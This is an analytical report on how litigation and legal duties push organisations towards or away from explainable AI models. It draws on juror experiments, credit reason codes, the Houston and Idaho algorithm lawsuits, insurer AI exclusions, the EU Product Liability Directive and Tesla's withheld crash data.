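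The team randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions. In the first, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist then read it once. In the second, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, the AI was right and the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleed.

Nearly 75 percent of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed to meet the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the radiologist who read it twice. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 points. The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent that Bernstein's team found when no AI was involved, although comparing separate samples is risky.

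The second radiologist read the scan an extra time and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, so jurors may have rewarded the extra effort, the independence or both. A hospital would want to know which, because an extra reading takes time, while asking for an opinion before revealing the AI's answer might not.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, also argues that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with the AI, so patients may undergo unnecessary scans and tests. A radiologist in that position orders the test partly to protect herself against a lawsuit, even if she is fairly sure the AI's flag is a false alarm.

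### Would an explanation change who gets the blame?

An experiment outside malpractice did vary whether the AI gave a reason for its decision. For *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI system rejected a woman's job application. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or cited her being a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

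The other two studies were set in a hospital emergency room. Taylor arrived with possible symptoms of a heart attack or, in some versions of the third study, kidney failure. The AI classified Taylor as non-critical, and she waited eight hours before she either received medication or died. Again, the AI gave either no reason, an ordinary medical reason or a discriminatory one.

Across the three studies, the ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone. The discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the company or hospital. An incriminating explanation could therefore hurt an organisation considerably in a dispute, while an innocuous one might not help it. That would give an organisation that expects a dispute a reason to avoid models that produce explanations, unless it is confident about what the explanations will show.

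The studies measured blame rather than verdicts. The user was an organisation, so they cannot show how jurors would judge a doctor who had read an explanation and ignored it. Each explanation was a single sentence that participants had no reason to doubt, whereas in court an opposing expert could challenge it. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake.

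Research on self-driving cars has focused on who was in control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reports that people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. People also assigned more responsibility to manufacturers and the government when an autonomous car caused a crash than when a human driver did.

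Results for cars that share control with a driver are harder to interpret. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and the human had both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. These experiments varied the amount of automation but did not compare a car whose decision engineers could explain with one whose decision they could not. Real juries have also started to divide this kind of fault, as in the 2025 verdict against Tesla. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) argues that manufacturers who cannot predict their liability will charge much higher prices.

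### Blame that the software cannot bear

Some jurors will blame the AI, but software cannot be a defendant or pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how jurors reassign that blame when they cannot assign it to the AI. Mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

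After removing the AI, participants moved at least part of its fault to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 judgements that had given it some. Some participants had only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for this, the researchers still found a shift towards the user or the victim in 26 of the 95 judgements they could analyse. One participant first gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. After removing the AI, the same person gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45.

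The hypothetical cases involved generative AI, including a system that deleted business data, and none was a radiology claim. Still, they suggest that jurors may shift some of the blame from AI software to a professional who used it. Such a shift can also leave a victim with no compensation, because the strictest rule on a victim's own negligence bars recovery by anyone even 1 percent at fault.

### From an invented case to a real claim

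Tobia and colleagues took their scenario from earlier work by W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, who responded in a commentary, *How much can potential jurors tell us about liability* (2021). Price, Gerke and Cohen call the experiment an important empirical look at the problem. They explain that doctors will rely on AI more if using it protects them from liability, and will adopt it more slowly if departing from standard practice exposes them to liability.

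Tobia and colleagues collected questionnaire ratings, not verdicts. They point out that real jurors would normally hear one expert in favour of taking the AI's advice and another against it, and that only a fraction of malpractice suits reach a jury. They also excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey for failing comprehension checks. A court cannot remove jurors for failing such checks, though including these participants did not change the study's main results.

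The experiments also hold the harm constant, while a doctor has to consider how likely it is:

*risk of liability* = *P(harm)* × *P(liable, given harm)*

Suppose a doctor thinks that following the AI has a 20 percent chance of harming the patient, and that a jury would hold her liable for that harm 30 percent of the time. Her risk of liability is then 6 percent. If rejecting the advice has only a 5 percent chance of causing harm, her risk is 3 percent even if a jury would hold her liable 60 percent of the time. The vignettes concern only how likely jurors are to find a doctor liable once harm has occurred. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may therefore lower both her own risk of liability and the patient's risk of harm by overruling it.

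The experiments matter even when cases settle, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State that such results could help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product, require a particular routine or settle a claim. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* has already advised clinicians to follow AI recommendations unless they feel strongly that the AI is wrong. The studies could therefore change how doctors behave even if they predict verdicts poorly.

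### What a hospital's lawyer would ask for

A hospital lawyer who took these experiments seriously would first want doctors to follow the AI or have a good reason not to. That doesn't require an interpretable model, and it could even reduce demand for one, since a doctor who expects to follow the advice anyway has less use for an explanation.

The lawyer would also want records. A radiologist who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result has to be able to prove it, perhaps with a time-stamped first report that nobody can edit later. The hospital also needs to keep the AI's output and record which software version produced it. These records document how people used the model, and keeping them doesn't require the model to be interpretable.

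Finally, the lawyer would ask the vendor for error rates, preferably measured on patients like the hospital's own. The false omission rate and the share of alarms that are false depend on how common the condition is, so figures from a specialist stroke centre may be misleading in a general hospital. A good validation study could also help jurors understand why a careful radiologist might disagree with the AI.

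An explanation could still help a radiologist who overrules a flag. If the program highlighted a harmless artefact at the edge of the image, she could record why she dismissed it. But if it highlighted the bleed itself, the patient's lawyer could use the image as strong evidence against her. None of the medical experiments tested either situation, so although there is some evidence for paying for error rates and better records, there is none yet for paying extra for an interpretable model.

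## Where has legal exposure led organisations to choose explainable models?

US consumer lending is the best example. The law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and many lenders use scoring models that supply those reasons. Elsewhere, legal pressure has more often led organisations to abandon a model or disclose more about it than to replace it with one people can follow.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Court records document a few changes of model. Some companies say they designed a product to meet a legal duty, although they may say so partly to sell it. For many common practices, the link to the law is only plausible.

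### How a scorecard produces reasons

The duty to send adverse action notices comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976 to require reasons, and from Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must tell an applicant the main factors that counted against her, not just that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule advises that listing more than four factors is unlikely to help. A lender that breaks the rule may owe an applicant actual damages, legal fees and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at the lesser of $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth.

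Lenders usually give the reasons as reason codes, standard phrases such as "length of employment" that correspond to factors in the model. Suppose Dana Reyes's lender had used a scorecard with a pass mark of 600. It would find the reasons to give her by comparing her points on each factor with other people's.

| Factor | Reyes | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
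| Income | 140 | 150 | 185 |
| Existing debts | 135 | 160 | 150 |
| Rent payments | 165 | 155 | 150 |
| Time in job | 110 | 150 | 140 |
| Total | 550 | 615 | 625 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, Reyes lost the most points on time in job (40) and debts (25). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on income (45) and time in job (30). The commentary accepts either comparison, so a notice with two reasons could mention her debts or her income, depending on which comparison the lender chose. Even an interpretable model therefore does not determine which reasons are the main ones, but anyone with the table can redo the subtraction and see how the lender arrived at them.

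A neural network has no fixed number of points for time in job, because the effect of a short employment record depends on the rest of the application. The lender has to take the reasons for its decision from a post-hoc explanation, which may not accurately reflect how the network produced its result.

Reason codes also matter outside lending. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers, landlords and insurers to notify people when they take adverse action because of a consumer report. Those that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

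### Scorecards, constrained networks and added tools

Scorecards predate the notice requirement, so it can't explain why lenders first adopted them. Fair, Isaac and Company, now FICO, sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, 18 years before Congress required lenders to give reasons. The law may explain why lenders kept scorecards after more complicated models became available, but so may low running costs, the demands of bank examiners and habit. The link is plausible, but the continued use of scorecards isn't enough to establish it.

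Companies that sell newer models provide better evidence. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sells a neural-network scoring method called NeuroDecision and advertises that it can generate reason codes. The method constrains the network so that each input can move the score in only one direction. For example, an extra missed payment can never raise it. This makes the network easier to explain than an ordinary one, though still harder to follow than a scorecard. Equifax gives a legal reason for this design choice in its marketing material.

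Other lenders use a less restricted model and add a feature attribution tool that selects reasons for the notice. The duty to give reasons can therefore create a market for explanation software without making models simpler. A lender choosing between the two approaches has to weigh the less restricted model's extra accuracy against the risk that an opposing expert will show that the reasons in the notice were wrong.

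### The consumer bureau's withdrawn guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they had to give accurate, specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In practice, a lender that could not give accurate reasons could not lawfully use the model. A law firm warned at the time in a note on JD Supra that buying the model from another company was no excuse.

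The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026, counts nearly 70 guidance documents that the bureau revoked in May 2025. It also notes that the bureau had dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. The bureau's reasons for withdrawing the guidance were not specific to AI. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau argued that guidance should not go further than statutes and regulations, and that it should reissue even lawful guidance only where this would reduce the burden of compliance. It continued to withdraw guidance in January 2026, including another statement on equal credit that concerned immigration status, as Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending* describes.

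The act and Regulation B still apply after the circular's withdrawal, so lenders must still give specific reasons and refused applicants can still sue. But the bureau is now less likely to investigate a lender whose reasons are vague or wrong. If the threat of investigation kept lenders away from opaque models, they should have started moving towards them after May 2025. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this shift, because lenders rarely publish details of their models.

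### Houston's teacher scores

Public bodies have a constitutional reason to explain their decisions. They cannot take away a person's property without due process, which includes a fair chance to show that the decision was a mistake. Property can include a job under contract or a welfare benefit.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the teachers' union and nine teachers challenged the use of a secret algorithm to rate teachers. According to *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software company SAS estimated how much each teacher's pupils had improved on standardised tests compared with the statewide average. It then divided each estimate by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the results into five ratings. A result below -2 earned the lowest rating.

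A small mistake could change a teacher's rating near the boundary. If the standard error was 2, dividing an estimate of -3.98 by it gave -1.99, while an estimate of -4.02 gave -2.01 and the lowest rating. The district used these scores to identify ineffective teachers, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of those it rated ineffective.

SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores or hire anyone else to check them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' results. A teacher would therefore have needed everyone's data to verify her own score.

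The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests for which the laboratory's samples were destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. By the same reasoning, the Houston court let the teachers go to trial on their claim that they had no meaningful way to find errors. It did not order SAS to reveal its code, saying that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

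The court dismissed the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". That left the teachers' claim about checking the calculation. A secret scorecard would have had the same problem, while an opaque model might have survived the challenge if a teacher's expert could have rerun it with the full data.

### What Houston did next

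The district ended its contract with SAS in 2016, two years after the teachers sued and a year before the ruling. It told the court that it was still considering value-added products, including SAS's. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district then agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. The American Federation of Teachers said that this ended the practice because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. The case is well-documented evidence that a lawsuit changed how an organisation used a model, but the district did not replace the model with an explainable one.

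Eight years later, Houston Independent School District adopted something closer to an explainable model. Its guide to the 2025-26 teacher ratings, *TES At-a-Glance* (2025), lists the points awarded for every result. Test results account for 35 points out of 100. Maths and reading teachers in the middle grades earn these points on three measures, according to how they rank against other teachers in the same group. A teacher in the 78th percentile on all three gets 6 + 13 + 3 = 22 points. A teacher in the 39th percentile on all three gets 4 + 11 + 2 = 17, but would get 22 in the 40th.

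The district has made the rule public and anyone can follow its arithmetic, but a teacher still cannot confirm her percentile without her colleagues' results. The same dependence on other people's data troubled the court in 2017.

The lawsuit may have influenced the new design, but the evidence is thin. Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* reports that the district consulted more than 3,000 teachers and leaders, and that the superintendent pointed to results from a similar system in Dallas, but it does not connect the design to the settlement. It also quotes the president of another teachers' group as saying that the system penalises teachers with high-achieving pupils. The plaintiffs had made much the same complaint about the SAS scores, so the simpler method did not resolve it.

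### Idaho's disability budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong* suggests that using an interpretable model may not prevent litigation. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare used a software tool to set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. When the department reduced some of these budgets in 2011, recipients sued.

*Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes a tool that did little more than add and subtract. An assessor recorded a person's needs, and the software adjusted a starting amount to match. One plaintiff's amount started at $24,476.75. The tool deducted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

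The department sent participants a copy of this calculation, but its notices still failed the constitutional test because they did not include the reason a budget had fallen since the previous year. Finding that reason requires comparing the two years' calculations. If a participant's budget fell by $4,000, she needed to know whether the assessor had recorded different needs or the department had changed the amount it paid for them, because she would challenge those decisions differently.

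The tool was also unreliable. The department started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 (21 percent) to build it. (The court put the loss at 66 percent, apparently leaving out the first batch of discarded records.) Staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants. Before the department abolished human reviews, reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the overall error rate, because people with the strongest complaints were more likely to ask for a review. But the department had never checked how many budgets were too low, and the court held that the tool's unreliability violated due process.

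A program manager testified that the department had always intended to test the tool regularly, but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it during the lawsuit. The lawsuit therefore delayed repair of the faults it had exposed.

### A replacement that Idaho could not use

The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the department's budget models, software and data. The department also agreed to a settlement that required a new budget tool. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists other terms, including clearer notices, a written standard for people seeking a higher budget, and copies of the assessors' scoring booklet.

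The state had a strong financial reason to finish the new tool, because until it does, participants keep the highest budget they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale after a working group that included lawyers for the participants compared three options. But the publisher would not let participants see the user's manual. In 2023 a judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), and the publisher later stopped working with the state.

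By the time of the court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the department had missed a June 2022 deadline and had to start again. The judge held it in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He faulted the department for postponing the new tool on its own authority when federal funding conditions would have required it to run the old and new assessments together. He did not blame it for choosing a secret method, since nobody seemed to have foreseen the dispute over the manual.

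The state was still searching in September 2025, when it held public sessions on choosing an assessment (ACLU of Idaho, *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). In April 2026, the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reported that legislators had partly reversed a 2022 pay rise for care providers. Some legislators argued that the state had intended the money partly for a new budget tool that never arrived.

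According to the court record, Idaho's participants gained a right to much better information. But more than nine years after the department agreed to replace its model, the lawsuit had not produced a working replacement. Before choosing a tool, future buyers can at least ask whether they may publish its manual.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Litigation risk can affect an organisation that has never been sued, because its insurer may refuse to cover claims about AI. The organisation must then pay any such claims itself, buy separate cover or persuade its software supplier to accept the risk.

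In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which summarised a Financial Times report. AIG's filing concerned generative AI, while WR Berkley proposed to exclude any claim arising from any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. An approved exclusion lets an insurer act quickly later, so the filings are better evidence of insurers' worries than of what policies covered at the time.

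Opacity is one of those worries. Dennis Bertram, who runs European cyber insurance at Mosaic, said that AI was "too much of a black box". Mosaic covered some software with AI features but declined to insure the risks of large language models. An insurer that distinguishes between kinds of AI in this way gives its customers a reason to prefer systems it can assess. WR Berkley's wording would not give them that reason, because it would exclude claims about a small decision tree as well as claims about a chatbot. A customer with that policy could save money by avoiding AI, but not by choosing an interpretable kind.

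Insurers might also be able to price the risk of a model without understanding how it works. They insure drivers without knowing how drivers think, because they have records of millions of accidents. A new AI product has no such history, and its errors may affect thousands of customers at once, so it is hard to insure even if its developer can explain it. Test results and a few years of claims data could therefore do more than an explanation to persuade insurers to cover AI again.

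*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should demand transparency and good risk management instead of excluding AI, citing cybersecurity insurance as a model. The proposal is sensible, but the filings of late 2025 show insurers preparing to withdraw cover and contain no evidence that a customer changed its model as a result.

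### What buyers ask of vendors

A lender that buys a scoring model is still responsible for its adverse action notices, so it has good reason to demand reason codes from the vendor. A cautious lender would also ask the vendor to keep old versions of the model, let an expert test them, and pay if the reason codes turn out to be wrong. It is hard to know how many lenders insist on such terms, because the contracts are usually confidential.

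In Houston and Idaho, a buyer's legal duty conflicted with a vendor's secrecy. SAS did not open its code even to keep Houston's business, and the publisher of the Supports Intensity Scale gave up a state customer to protect a manual. Both sold the same product to many other buyers, so disclosure to one could have cost them more than the contract was worth. One buyer's legal trouble may not be enough to change such a product. Lenders have more influence because they must all give applicants the same kinds of reasons, so it is worthwhile for a company like Equifax to design a model that provides them.

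### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning those less safe than people are entitled to expect. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose. The patient must normally prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult if only the manufacturer has the data. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This duty is narrower than American discovery. The judge must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary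 and proportionate, but can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 tells the judge to presume that the pump was defective. Suppose instead that it hands over the dose records and test results, and the patient's expert still cannot work out why the model chose that dose. The judge must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

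- the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity
- the patient shows that they are at least likely, for example with records of similar overdoses from other pumps

The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics or how these make proof harder. The manufacturer can dispute that proof is difficult or rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that the patient's own sensor had failed.

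The presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges must ordinarily be fully convinced of a fact, so a claimant who only has to show that a defect is likely gains a good deal. In Ireland, civil claimants already win on the balance of probabilities, so the gain should be smaller.

The rule increases a manufacturer's legal risk if its model is opaque. If the patient's expert can follow how the pump chose the dose, the manufacturer can argue that proof is not excessively difficult and that the patient should have to meet the ordinary standard. But a clear explanation may also help the expert find a real defect. A manufacturer with an opaque model can still try to rebut the presumption with detailed logs and good tests, so the directive may increase spending on those as much as on interpretable models. These effects are predictions, since no court has yet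 applied these provisions to a product they cover.

The directive also leaves out many of the disputes that created demand for explanations in the United States. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help Reyes challenge a refused loan or a Houston teacher challenge the loss of a job.

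Judges decide these cases without juries, often with help from a court-appointed expert, so manufacturers have less reason to pay for explanations designed to impress laypeople. Unlike jurors, judges also give reasons for their decisions, so manufacturers should be able to learn from each ruling which explanations and tests were good enough.

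## When does legal exposure reward keeping a model opaque?

An opaque model helps a defendant most when the claimant has to prove what went wrong inside it and has no other way to win. Opacity is worthwhile only if this advantage outweighs the higher cost of defending such a model, and the advantage can disappear if the law presumes a defect or a jury decides that the company hid evidence. An organisation may prefer opacity for four reasons: the claimant bears the burden of proof, a readable model is easier to attack, testing could produce damaging results, and secrecy has commercial value.

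### The burden of proof

In a negligence suit, the claimant must normally prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If a neural network steers a car into a wall and nobody can work out why, she may be unable to prove either. Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell examined this problem in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022). They expect opacity to hinder all kinds of tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence), according to *ACM FAccT 2022*, a summary from their research centre (Dela Cruz, 2022).

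The three researchers want explanations to fit the facts that a claimant has to prove. A claimant who argues that the manufacturer should have limited its driving software to motorways needs to know where the car was and whether the software was on, but not how the network recognises a pedestrian. If she argues that the manufacturer trained the network carelessly, she will probably need to know much more. Opacity therefore protects a defendant against some claims far better than others.

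For claims that do depend on the network, *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) predicts that opacity will remain one of the most serious obstacles to proving causation, even with post-hoc explanations. Courts can partly address this with *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a judge or jury infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. *Clinical negligence in an age of machine learning* says the doctrine may suit AI well but warns that it depends heavily on judges' discretion, so some claimants would still get nothing.

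There seems to be no documented tort case that a claimant lost because nobody could explain a neural network. The closest examples come from other areas of law, and they concern missing information more than complexity. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a challenge to a visa refusal. Immigration officers had used a program called Chinook, which displayed applicants' details and offered ready-made reasons for refusal. The government described it as merely an interface. Officials deleted its spreadsheets daily, and the court considered the officers' working notes irrelevant, so the applicant could not investigate whether the program had influenced the decision.

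Cen and colleagues call this sort of problem a Catch-22 because the claimant cannot justify a request for access without information that only access would provide. A company can make a claim even harder to pursue by denying that its software decided anything. Two Black homeowners are suing the insurer State Farm for discrimination. State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated tools on claims but says employees used their own judgement in each case. If the court agrees, the homeowners may have to sue individually, because a class action needs a policy or practice that affected everyone in the class.

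*Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025), which draws on interviews with twenty people experienced in public interest litigation, advocacy or technology law, points out that few important cases about automated decisions have reached court in Australia. This shortage is consistent with opacity deterring claimants, but Australian courts also often order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, which would deter people whatever the technology. And opacity did not protect the travel website Trivago, which lost a case brought by the consumer regulator over misleading claims about how its ranking algorithm worked.

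### A readable model is easier to attack

Australia's Robodebt scheme also shows how exposed a simple method can be, because a lawyer can explain its mistake to a judge in a minute or two. The scheme tried to recover welfare payments by averaging a person's annual income over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first six months, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The scheme would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and could send her a bill.

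The government settled a class action by agreeing to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices. Although the method was simple, the remedy came slowly. Fraser and Stardust note that tribunal decisions, news reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee all failed to stop the scheme before the lawsuit did.

A defendant in the United States could reasonably conclude that a model nobody can read is safer. The patent expert in *Jackson v. Nuvasive* made it easy for his opponents to attack him when he listed the inputs to his tool, and reviewers found FST's hidden rule only after they obtained the code. Cen and colleagues report that when courts compelled disclosure, clear flaws often led to settlements.

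But an organisation's own engineers cannot read an opaque model either. The designers of the tuberculosis program would have seen their mistake before anyone was hurt if they had been looking at a scorecard with points for "portable machine". A readable model helps an organisation that looks for faults and fixes them. If the organisation finds a fault and does not fix it, its legal position is worse than before, because an opponent can show that it knew.

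### Internal tests and privilege

An opponent can usually obtain internal test results in discovery, along with any explanations engineers produced while checking the model. Suppose Dana Reyes's lender ran a test in March and found that rent records acted as a proxy for race, but kept using them. An internal memo about the test would be some of Reyes's best evidence that the lender knew. A lender that never ran the test has no such memo, so a cautious lawyer may advise against testing.

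Idaho's department received such advice about its disability budget tool during the lawsuit. That tool was simple, so the incentive to avoid testing isn't limited to opaque models. Avoiding tests does more harm when the model is opaque, because its owner relies on test results to show that the output is reliable. A lender that avoids tests to keep bad results out of court will also have no favorable results to present there.

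Lawyers can also try to keep a test confidential by running it under privilege. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine also protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. To help them advise the lender on its legal risk, the lender's lawyers might therefore hire a statistician to look for proxies and report only to them.

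These protections have limits:

- Privilege protects the statistician's report to the lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If rent records drive the model's refusals, Reyes's expert can still discover this by testing the model.
- Sending a routine business test through the legal department does not usually make it privileged.
- An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent.
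- A party that relies on a privileged report in court generally gives up the protection, and often has to disclose related material as well.

The last limit makes a privileged test a poor substitute for a validation study. The lender has to decide whether to run the test under privilege before it knows the result, and so before it knows whether it will want to publish the report. It could run a privileged test, repair the model and then pay for an open test of the new version. That would probably help future applicants, but Reyes, whom the old version refused, would learn nothing from a published study of the new one.

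### The commercial value of secrecy

Companies also keep models secret to protect them from competitors, and outsiders often cannot tell this motive from a wish to avoid lawsuits. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors, Meta said it withheld the mix of data used to train its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons". The plaintiffs alleged that Meta wanted to avoid scrutiny from people whose books it had copied, and Meta may have had both motives.

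Commercial value gives a company a reason to keep a model secret, but not to make it complex, since a lender can keep a scorecard secret as easily as a neural network. But a scorecard is harder to protect once an outsider has seen it, because a person can memorise a dozen point values but not a billion weights. A company may therefore resist inspection of a simple model more strongly than inspection of a complicated one. Cen and colleagues suggest that a company could offer a substitute for full access, such as a representative sample of its data or supervised testing, if that would answer the opponent's question.

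Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) write in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that developers and users of AI sometimes exploit its black-box nature to evade liability, but they assert this in passing and do not test it. It is much easier to show that a company benefited from opacity than to show that it chose an opaque model for that purpose. Any document recording such a choice would probably be a confidential exchange with a lawyer, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence either way.

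### What a year of lawsuits might cost

Suppose a company expects ten suits a year and pays $5 million in damages each time it loses. It spends $1 million per suit to defend an opaque model, because it has to pay experts to run tests and lawyers to argue over access. Defending an interpretable model costs $0.3 million per suit. The company's annual cost is then:

*total* = 10 × (*loss rate* × $5 million + *defence cost per suit*)

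| Model | Loss rate | Damages | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 20% | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| Opaque | 10% | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Opaque, if claimants find proof even harder | 5% | $2.5 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Opaque, if the law presumes a defect | 30% | $15 million | $10 million | $25 million |

In this invented example, the opaque model costs $0.7 million more per suit to defend, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss rate by more than 14 percentage points ($0.7 million divided by $5 million). Reducing the rate from 20 percent to 10 isn't enough, but reducing it to 5 is. A presumption of defect, like the one in the EU's revised directive, could make opacity very expensive.

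Larger damages make opacity more attractive. If a company loses 10 percent of cases with the opaque model and 20 percent with the interpretable one, the two models cost the same when each loss costs $7 million. At $20 million per loss, the opaque model costs $30 million a year and the interpretable one $43 million. A company sued over deaths and severe injuries may therefore gain more from opacity than a lender sued over refused loans.

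Opacity may also reduce the number of suits. Many American injury lawyers work for a share of the award, often about a third. With a 10 percent chance of winning $5 million, such a lawyer can expect about $167,000, which may not cover the cost of the experts needed to test the model. If half the claimants could not find a lawyer, the opaque model's total would fall from $15 million to $7.5 million. This may be the greatest advantage of opacity, but it is hard to measure because nobody counts the cases that lawyers turn down.

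Access can be expensive even for wealthy claimants. In the copyright suit that *The New York Times* brought against Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI provided two virtual computers on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. Cen and colleagues report that the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other. A complicated system can also be expensive for the defendant. OpenAI later complained that the newspapers wanted it to answer nearly 500 million requests for admission.

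An interpretable model might also reduce the number of suits if its owner used it to find and fix faults. With six suits a year instead of ten, its total would be $7.8 million. The calculation assumes that every loss costs the same, but a jury that thinks a company has behaved badly may award far more than usual.

### What the plaintiffs recovered in Benavides v. Tesla

Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell's plain-language article *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (Route Fifty, 2022) uses Tesla's Autopilot, which relies on deep neural networks, as an example of a possible black box. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case about Autopilot.

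On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to find a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

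Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024 and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Working from a forensic copy, he found the data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

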